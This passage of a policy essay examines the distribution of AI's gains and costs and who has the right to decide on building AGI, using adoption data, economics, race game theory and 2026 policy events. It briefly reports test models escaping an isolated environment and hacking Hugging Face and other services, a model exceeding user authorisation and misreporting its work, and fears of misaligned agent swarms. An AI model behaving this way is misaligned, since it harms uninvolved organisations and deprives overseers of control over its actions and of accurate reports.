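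The medallists don't oppose AI in research, and their complaint could apply to specialised systems as well as general ones. A model that only proved theorems could use up the open problems just as fast. In October eight Chinese institutions formed an alliance to build specialised AI for mathematics, including systems that propose conjectures, and it could have the same effect if its members compete to solve famous problems. Medicine is different, because a drug that works helps the patient even if nobody understands how the model found it. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula holds benefits in much the same way, but a doctoral student who has spent three years on a problem to learn how to do research doesn't get that benefit when a model solves it.

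## Who has gained and who has borne the costs

OpenAI says AGI should benefit "all of humanity", which includes both the patient who gets a better drug and the doctoral student whose thesis problem a machine solves first. Taken literally, this means everyone ends up better off. Economists often use a weaker test, in which the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Some people have already lost, so AI can pass only the weaker test unless somebody compensates them.

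People can gain from AI by having access to it, by earning more because of it, or by owning part of a company that profits from it. They can also lose a job, a quiet neighbourhood or control over their own work. The same person can both gain and lose. For example, an illustrator might use a free chatbot to chase late payments from clients, then lose work when those clients switch to an image generator.

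### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). That is about a billion people, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, though that figure includes people outside that age range. The table combines these figures with earlier ones from IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026).

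| People aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North (mostly richer countries) | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South (mostly poorer countries) | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's share divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed. In the latest quarter, use grew by about 5% in both. When two groups grow at the same rate, the gap in points widens until the leading group starts to run out of new users.

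These numbers are rough. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that the company starts with data from its own products and adjusts for each country's devices and internet access. The data come mainly from Windows computers, Bing and Copilot, cover Apple devices only partly, and are incomplete for China, Russia and Iran, according to the Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Many people in poorer countries go online only by phone, so the estimates are probably least reliable there. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

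Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences between countries. The United States ranked only 21st for AI use in early 2026, with 31.3% of working-age people using it. Vietnam, a much poorer country, had reached 27.9% by the second quarter, according to VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á* (2026).

In 2025, economists from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke reported that more than 70% of messages in a sample of about a million ChatGPT conversations were unrelated to paid work. People mostly wanted practical advice, information or help with writing. VietNamNet reports that in poorer countries, the share of chatbot use devoted to schoolwork is 32% above the world average, and the share devoted to teaching oneself new skills is 29% above it. This supports the builders' claim that one broad model can help people for whom nobody would have built a special product.

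Many people have no access to AI at all. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) counts nearly four billion people who lack the basics needed to take part in an AI economy. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's population but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and 900 million people there are offline. The number offline matters far more for access than the shortage of data centres, because a student in Accra with an internet connection can use a data centre in Virginia.

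### What users get

The best evidence of benefits in poorer countries comes from specific projects. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori, which works by text message on basic phones, produced nearly a year's worth of learning for as little as $5 a student, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). AI lets clinics in Bangladesh screen 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560. None of these uses requires a machine that can do almost any intellectual task, and the World Bank advises most poor countries to adapt small, cheap systems instead of trying to build frontier models.

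One in five small firms the bank surveyed in six developing economies uses a chatbot, mainly to search, write and translate. But it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI has sped up growth, created more and better jobs or improved public services on a large scale. Imported systems can also give bad advice. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

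National accounts mostly leave out the value people get from using generative AI for free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. Across 82 million adult users, this comes to about $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion that the leading companies earned from generative AI in the United States. The estimate may be high, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but a quarter of that amount would still be more than three times the companies' revenue.

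### Growth without much productivity, so far

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026), who was Barack Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with a version that had no data-centre boom. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. In IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*, he estimates that foreign suppliers receive about three quarters of the money. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the effect on GDP is 0.6%, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower, or around half a million people.

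These gains come from the spending itself, so they don't depend on whether the chips ever do anything useful, and they would largely reverse if the boom ended. Some of them come at the expense of people who want to buy or build a house, because the American economy was already near full employment and the extra demand pushes up interest rates.

AI would have a more lasting effect if it let people produce more per hour. Furman thinks it is starting to, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion and says the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more sceptical. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026,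 but a measure that adjusts for how hard people and machines are working grew by only 0.07%.

That comparison slightly overstates the case because the stricter measure also removes the benefit of giving workers more equipment, and new computers are one way AI might help them. The data also end before the most capable models of 2026 came into use.

### Pay and hiring

AI helps with some tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and assessors rated their work 18% higher. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, and the least experienced agents improved most.

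Workers who save time with chatbots don't necessarily earn more. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. Users saved about 3% of their time, and only 3–7% of that gain reached their pay. For someone earning $50,000 a year, that is a raise of $45 to $105. Employers may have kept the rest, or workers may have taken it as slightly easier days.

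People who sell their work piece by piece have less protection. According to research that Marciniak cites, freelancers in the most exposed fields, even those with strong records, got fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT and the main image generators appeared. Their clients presumably gained, since they could now get a logo or a translation more cheaply.

In call centres, AI can help workers and still threaten their occupation. The research firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which had followed more than a decade of growth. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved to other customer-service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. The industry's association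 in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so some of the work may have moved to cheaper countries. The World Bank worries that AI will close off these jobs, which have been a route into the middle class.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as one possible cause. But the estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. White-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, when chatbots were new and unreliable, interest rates had just risen steeply and technology companies were undoing their pandemic hiring.

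In a 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues dealt with some of these problems by using payroll records to compare occupations inside the same firms, so that anything that affected a whole firm equally would cancel out. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. This is better evidence that AI is reducing entry-level hiring, though high interest rates might also lead a firm to cut junior programmers before junior nurses.

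Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on work across the whole economy as small and somewhat mixed. Goldman Sachs expects no faster displacement of workers before 2028, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that Furman told Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein his greatest fear is a recession, in which firms might lay people off and never rehire them.

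### Shareholders

The developers' founders and early investors have made large gains, and so have other people who own shares. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly 90% of the shares that households own, and the poorer half hold about 1%, according to Federal Reserve figures.

Some of this wealth reaches other people when its owners spend it. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025, since households spend about 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of stock-market wealth. At that rate, a couple whose shares rise by $200,000 would spend $5,400 more, and a restaurant they visit may hire another waiter. The Business Times reports that forecasters expect top earners to keep spending while benefit cuts and energy costs squeeze poorer households.

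Shareholders could also lose a great deal. Bernstein, another former White House economist, puts the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thinks it needs $2–3 trillion to justify its investment. If that revenue never comes, users will have enjoyed services that investors partly paid for. Similarly, Marciniak recounts that several of the companies that laid fibre-optic networks in the 1990s went bankrupt, but people went on using the cables for years. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables, so a crash would leave less behind.

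### Data workers and creators

Time magazine reported that OpenAI paid the employer of Kenyan labellers $12.50 an hour for their work, while the labellers took home less than $2. Developers have since needed more specialised help, and in 2025 the recruitment company Mercor said it paid its contractors, who include doctors and lawyers, an average of more than $85 an hour. But neither group normally owns a share of the models it improves, and a lawyer who teaches a model to review contracts may be helping to reduce the demand for lawyers.

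AI developers mostly used the work of writers and artists without asking them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. That is less than a tenth of 1% of the company's market value in December 2026. The payment covers only the piracy, because the judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use under American copyright law and that the company could buy printed books and scan them for training. An author whose novel Anthropic bought second-hand gets nothing from the settlement. A German court took a stricter view in November 2025, finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

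### Electricity, water and the climate

Data centres burden people nearby, who may use AI no more than anyone else. Marciniak collects several cases. Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and contracts already signed could bring this to 31% by 2034. In West London, where data centres helped use up the local grid's capacity, some housing developers heard in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In 2024, a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre because the environmental assessment had not considered how climate change would affect Santiago's groundwater. Google then proposed an air-cooled design.

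The evidence on household bills is more mixed. A study for Virginia's legislature found that data centres there were paying the full cost of serving them, but that building enough power stations and lines for future demand could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's bill. Not all of that increase would be due to AI, since data centres also store photographs and stream films.

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026) that the race to AGI could hasten catastrophic climate change. They expect AI to account for 3% of the world's energy use by 2030 and fossil fuels to meet most of the added demand, but emissions need to fall by 18% before the end of the decade. AGI might find a solution, but they see little reason to think anyone can build it in time.

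The article's 3% is probably a share of electricity, not of all energy. Marciniak cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres of every kind used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and will more than double their use by 2030. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people consume, so 3% of electricity would be about 0.6% of all energy. This is still a burden, and a growing one when emissions have to shrink, but it is much smaller than the article suggests.

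Hattiangadi and colleagues also call the expectation that AGI will arrive soon "baseless", partly because nobody has a precise plan for building it. That is too dismissive, since engineers had no precise plan for AI's recent successes in mathematics either. But their climate argument depends only on the weaker claim that even a brilliant new power station design cuts no emissions until people have built it, which takes years.

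### The invisibility hypothesis

People in poorer countries could also lose out even if AI doesn't take their jobs. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) argues that as AI systems take over decisions about credit, insurance, contracts and public programmes, they will favour "machine-legible" people, meaning those whose identity, transactions and work the systems can verify. The paper predicts that everyone else will become economically invisible, however useful their work is.

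A woman who sells tomatoes in a Lagos market might keep her accounts in her head. A local lender might know that she always repays, but an automated lender would have no record of her, so it would refuse the loan or charge her more. Without the loan she couldn't expand or register a business, so she would still have no records when she next applied. A clerk with a salary and a bank account would get credit easily, although AI could do the clerk's job much sooner than hers. Official estimates of automation don't count this kind of loss. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) reports that generative AI puts only 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones.

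Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best, AI gives everyone expert help and it no longer matters where a person lives. In the worst, rich countries stop needing poor people's labour. They observe that colonialism, for all its brutality, depended on the people it exploited, whereas an economy run by AGI might leave them out. They think the most likely future resembles the present but is more unequal, with the elites of poor countries sharing the gains and informal workers gradually losing ground.

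The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper presents no data to test it. AI could also have the opposite effect. Kenyan lenders have for years used mobile-phone records to offer small loans to people without bank accounts, and a system that understands speech could help the tomato seller keep accounts. Being visible to lenders also has risks, since the same records help them pursue her for debts. Researchers could test the hypothesis fairly by following informal traders before and after their lenders adopt AI and comparing how many get loans.

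### What experts expect

Many specialists expect the gains to be concentrated. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave an 18% chance that concentrated power and an unfair distribution of benefits would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. If companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, they put the chance at 11%, the same as for inequality and unemployment.

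"Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, the collapse of democracy around the world or a financial loss of more than $100 billion (four technology companies together planned to spend more than this in two months of 2026). One expert might have been imagining a dictatorship and another a stock-market crash, so the percentages show how worried these experts were more than what they thought would happen.

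The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, companies that supply computing power least vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that passengers are similarly exposed to aircraft makers' mistakes, but airlines are subject to mandatory standards and liability laws that AI companies mostly don't yet face.

### Access or ownership

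On an optimistic reading, access to AI spreads quickly and prices fall. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach poorer countries and electricity about 40, but middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank. Competition should help keep prices down. Furman observes in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman 2026) that people can easily switch between chatbots, and that Claude will explain how to move to ChatGPT if a customer complains about the bill. If switching stays easy, users will keep most of the value and shareholders may be disappointed.

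On the pessimistic reading, access to AI won't make up for lost income, since a translator can use the best chatbot for free and still lose her clients to it. If AI makes most labour less valuable, as Brynjolfsson fears, people's incomes will depend on what they own. Falling prices can't settle whether this reading or the optimistic one is right, because cheaper AI gives more people access to it but also lowers what companies will offer human translators.

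The share of American business income that goes to workers fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been falling since about 2000. If ownership increasingly determines who gains from AI, the workers' share should now fall faster in industries that use AI heavily than in similar ones that don't, and developers should earn high profits even though customers can leave. If users are keeping the gains, developers' profits should stay low, and people with access to AI should earn or learn more than comparable people without it.

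Researchers would need to follow the same workers and firms for years, as the Danish study did with official pay records. Few poor countries have records that complete, and a woman who sells tomatoes for cash may not appear in them.

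## Who should decide, and whether the course can change

Nobody has asked a tomato seller in Lagos whether she wants companies in California to build AGI. She isn't their customer or shareholder, and she can't vote for the governments that regulate them. An essay that the Imagining the Digital Future Center collected in 2023 asked who will "eventually get to decide" what general machine intelligence is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that if only large companies promote AGI as everyone's future, the choice of values becomes a matter of "power divorced from legitimacy".

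Companies building general-purpose AI often say it is coming anyway. If so, there is no decision for a tomato seller to take part in, and the only open question is who builds it first. But if people can still stop or redirect the technology, the companies need some right to make that choice for her.

### What could entitle a company to choose

Companies can point out that about a billion people use AI and that most of them chose to. The tile importer accepted her chatbot's terms and can cancel whenever she likes, but her consent covers only her own dealings with the company. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Those organisations had not agreed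 to take part in the test. The importer's subscription also helps pay for the next model, which she may not want.

A company can also say that it is obeying the law. A baker doesn't need a referendum to open a shop, and most people would find it oppressive if inventors had to ask permission for everything. Relying on existing law works well when legislators have already considered the risks, as they have for bakeries. Most laws that apply to AI companies predate general-purpose models, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence that legislators approve of AGI. The EU's AI Act does cover these models, but it regulates how companies supply them and lets them decide what to aim for.

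Anthropic and OpenAI can also point to their public-benefit missions, but the companies interpret "benefit" themselves, and the people who are supposed to receive it can't enforce the missions. Even Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, lost his case against the company without a ruling on whether it had kept to its mission.

Expert stewardship is the idea that the people who understand a dangerous technology best should look after it. Anthropic's founders defend their control of the company partly on this ground. Nick Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery shows that this idea leaves out the consent of the people at risk. A surgeon knows far more about the operation than her patient does, but she still needs his consent, because only he can say whether the extra years are worth the risk to him.

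Democratic approval is the best answer for a technology that could affect everyone, because it includes people who never buy the product, but it is also the hardest to obtain. American voters elected Donald Trump, who told the United Nations in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He could fairly claim an electoral mandate, but people who voted for him because of prices or immigration may disagree with him about AI, and the tomato seller cannot vote in American elections.

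Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a broader authority, in which the United Nations would work with regional organisations and independent assessors to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting the standards. Nigeria's government could then represent the tomato seller, however imperfectly. But a powerful country could ignore such a body, and the United States and China matter most.

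The case for requiring public approval gets stronger as more of the risk falls on people outside the transaction. Customers' consent and ordinary law are probably enough to justify releasing translation software, but they are a much weaker justification for releasing an agent that can break into other people's computers, or for building a system that might end human control.

### What people say they want

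Polls suggest that most people in the United States and Britain want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China, worked with Gallup on the survey, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's wish to slow AI development.

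Campaign groups have asked most of the survey questions about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% said either that developers should wait for proof of safety or that they should never build superhuman AI. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another group that campaigns for restrictions, and 60% supported a ban on developing AI "smarter than humans".

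These answers are probably sincere, but the questions made restraint seem to have little downside. Few people would object to waiting until something is safe. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned that waiting could delay a cancer treatment by ten years, or that China might not wait. The polls also predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have made people more cautious.

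The Pew Research Center came closer to asking what people want AI for. In June 2025 it surveyed 5,023 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. About three quarters still wanted AI to have at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and two thirds in developing medicines. Nearly three quarters wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith. It is hard to describe these people as for or against AI, and neither weather forecasting nor drug discovery obviously requires a system that can do everything.

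Dario Amodei thinks opposition to data centres is "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and he suggests remedies such as wage insurance. He may be right about many opponents, but some want a different decision, and a company that treats objections as anxiety will tend to offer them compensation instead.

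Citizens' assemblies give people time to learn about a subject before they give their views. In early 2024, sixty randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing how the European Union should use and regulate AI. Anthropic tried something similar online in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. Both exercises showed that ordinary people can discuss the subject sensibly, but the organisers did not ask them whether anyone should build AGI.

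### The race as a game

Public approval would matter little if rivalry forced every company to continue whatever people wanted. Economists describe this kind of trap as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Basu and Weibull (2024), in *A knowledge curse*, give an example that has nothing to do with AI but fits the argument well. With their numbers, and with two AI companies as the players, the choices look like this:

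| Company's payoff, then rival's | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 53, 53 | 0, 55 |
| Company races | 55, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 55 by racing and 53 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, and the rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1 instead of 53. In Basu and Weibull's story, the players were content with 53 each until somebody discovered the option that left them both worse off.

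Knowledge can do similar damage without giving anyone a new option, which Basu and Weibull call the knowledge curse. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in a bad state or a good one, and nobody can tell which. Two people make the same habitual choice, which pays each of them 4 in the bad state and 102 in the good one, or 53 on average. Then a scientist learns to tell the states apart. In the good state, either person can get 103 by switching to another choice while the other sticks to the habit, so both switch and each gets 2. In the bad state, the habit is still each person's best choice, so they go on getting 4. The discovery therefore lowers their average income from 53 to 3.

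Basu (2026) thinks AGI could turn out to be a discovery of this kind, and agrees with Sam Altman that the private sector can't deal with the problem alone. The example also gives a reason to be careful about what rivals tell one another. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in a model of an AI race that teams can take greater risks when they know how far ahead or behind they are. An inspector could therefore help by reporting that a company is following its safety rules, but also revealing that the company is three weeks from a breakthrough might make its rivals hurry.

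### What would change the game

The payoffs in the table aren't laws of nature. Suppose governments made any company that raced pay a penalty of 3, perhaps through strict liability for the harm it caused. Racing would then pay 52 against a rival that held back, and −2 against one that raced. Holding back would be better both times. If inspectors caught only half the companies that broke the rules, the penalty would have to be more than 4 to have the same effect. Better verification therefore allows milder punishment. (Liability has a limit that the arithmetic hides, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.)

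Companies that compete for years can also respond to each other. If a company raced and its rival raced too in the next round, the company would gain 2 once and then lose 52 every round. So an agreement could last, as long as each side could quickly see what the other was doing. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that an effective pause has to be collective and verifiable, and quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges disputes.

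A different goal could also change the game, since Basu and Weibull note that the curse disappears if people care enough about the common good. With the numbers in the table, they wouldn't have to care very much. If each company valued its rival's payoff at a tenth of its own, holding back against a restrained rival would be worth 58.3, compared with 55 for racing. Holding back would also be better against a rival that raced. Real companies may have far more to gain by racing, so they might need to be much less selfish than that.

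The prize for winning matters most. At the White House in September 2026, Trump said that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. But if Anthony Aguirre is right that nobody could control a superintelligent system, the winner would suffer along with everyone else. Suppose this cut the winner's payoff from 55 to 40. A company would then prefer to hold back as long as its rival did, and would race only if it expected the rival to. The two sides would need reassurance more than punishment, and reassurance is much easier to arrange. Many companies aren't racing for a single prize, however. For example, the second firm to make a good hearing aid can still sell it.

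### What people have and haven't held back

Past limits on technology give some support to both sides. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and countries have since phased out nearly all of them. But few companies made the gases, substitutes were being developed, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Human reproductive cloning has also remained off limits almost everywhere, though it offers a country little military or economic advantage.

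Restraint has worked less well for weapons. More than a hundred countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention after 1972, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after signing. In 1949 a committee of American scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, and most of its members hoped nobody would ever build one. President Truman went ahead a few months later, largely because he expected the Soviet Union to build one. By 1955 both countries had tested one.

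Governments failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons but did much to limit their spread, partly because inspectors could monitor uranium and reactors. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and about nine have them now.

So people have sometimes held back useful technologies. AI has military value, as the hydrogen bomb does, and like the ozone-destroying gases it comes from a few suppliers, in this case the chip makers through which Aguirre would enforce his caps. Having so few suppliers would make a ban on training enormous models easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, at least for a while. But no past agreement required countries to give up something they expected to bring both victory in war and a cure for cancer.

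### The call to pace the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet.

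Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. These steps closely match the verification and shared rules that could change the game in the table.

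Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct. Musk also endorsed the idea, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new abilities would do little to end a race, because companies would still be building more powerful systems. It would also leave outsiders knowing less about those systems.

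China is a harder problem for the plan. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. The state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The newspaper had an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is a good one, because a country has little reason to join an agreement designed to keep it behind.

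Amodei's essay shows that the heads of competing laboratories can agree in public that the present speed is a choice, and a bad one. But Amodei doesn't reconsider the goal. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he still expects AI to cure most major diseases. He writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that slowing down would give it time to deliberate, but a say only in how AGI is used would not let the public decide whether companies build it.

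Hattiangadi and colleagues, who doubt that AGI is near, think the alarm about rogue machines also draws attention away from decisions that people made. OpenAI trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with inadequate supervision. On this account, OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by running a better test, without needing an agreement with anyone else. The argument is persuasive about the July attack, but it doesn't resolve Amodei's worry that competition gives companies a reason to be careless again.

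### Competition law as an obstacle

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer warns that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control safety.

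In the game above, a company that slows down while its rival races gets nothing. A legal rule that lets companies slow down only on their own would therefore leave them with a reason to keep racing. The plaintiffs still have a point, since companies that agree to improve their products more slowly might also stop competing on price. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, while Altman said the work needn't wait for an exemption.

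The suit shows that the companies may have to defend an agreement in court, not that an agreement would be illegal. It also weakens the claim of inevitability in one respect, because a statute is part of what makes coordination difficult, and legislators can amend it.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes exceeded what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had already paused training of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, and had reportedly put its largest planned training run on hold (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*).

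OpenAI's decision to withhold this model shows that a company under intense competition can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a company could stop for years. OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold the model, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. It also kept pursuing general-purpose AI, and by November its next model, GPT-6.2, was designing proteins.

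### An accord without penalties and a bill without a majority

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had decided that the government should call all AI "super intelligence.") The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors to oversee the process. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

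Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Rival companies did sign it, as did the president, which shows that rivals can coordinate when they have to give up little. But the accord doesn't limit speed or capability, so in the table's terms, the companies agreed to race more carefully.

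The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, does address the goal. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could be forcibly dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

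Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Like the Future of Life Institute's definition, this is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. If the academics who declared in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived are right, the ban might cover chatbots people use today.

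It is hard to argue that a ban is unthinkable when legislators have drafted one, but the bill may not become law. Democrats won control of Congress in November, though not all of them support the bill, and Trump could veto it. The bill also directs the United States to seek similar restrictions abroad, without which developers in other countries could continue their work.

### Asking a judge to stop development

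On November 12, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The groups are suing under California's law against unfair business practices, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. In the complaint, they object to companies treating the development of unsafe products "as inevitable", according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

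State governments have made narrower requests. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states later sued to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had already stopped some training because of its own concerns, so the request may not have caused the pause.

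These cases give people who are neither customers nor shareholders a way to challenge the companies. But a judge has to decide whether the companies are breaking existing law, not whether general AI is worth having. If the non-profits won everything they asked for, one state court would halt much of the world's frontier research on behalf of four unelected organisations. That would be lawful, but people who object to a few executives deciding for everyone might not find it much more democratic.

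### A public builder

Governments can also build AI themselves. In September 2025, two public universities in Switzerland, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released a language model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion pieces of text in more than 1,000 languages. Anyone can download and adapt the model and inspect how it was trained. The developers left out material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even when the owners opted out after the material was collected.

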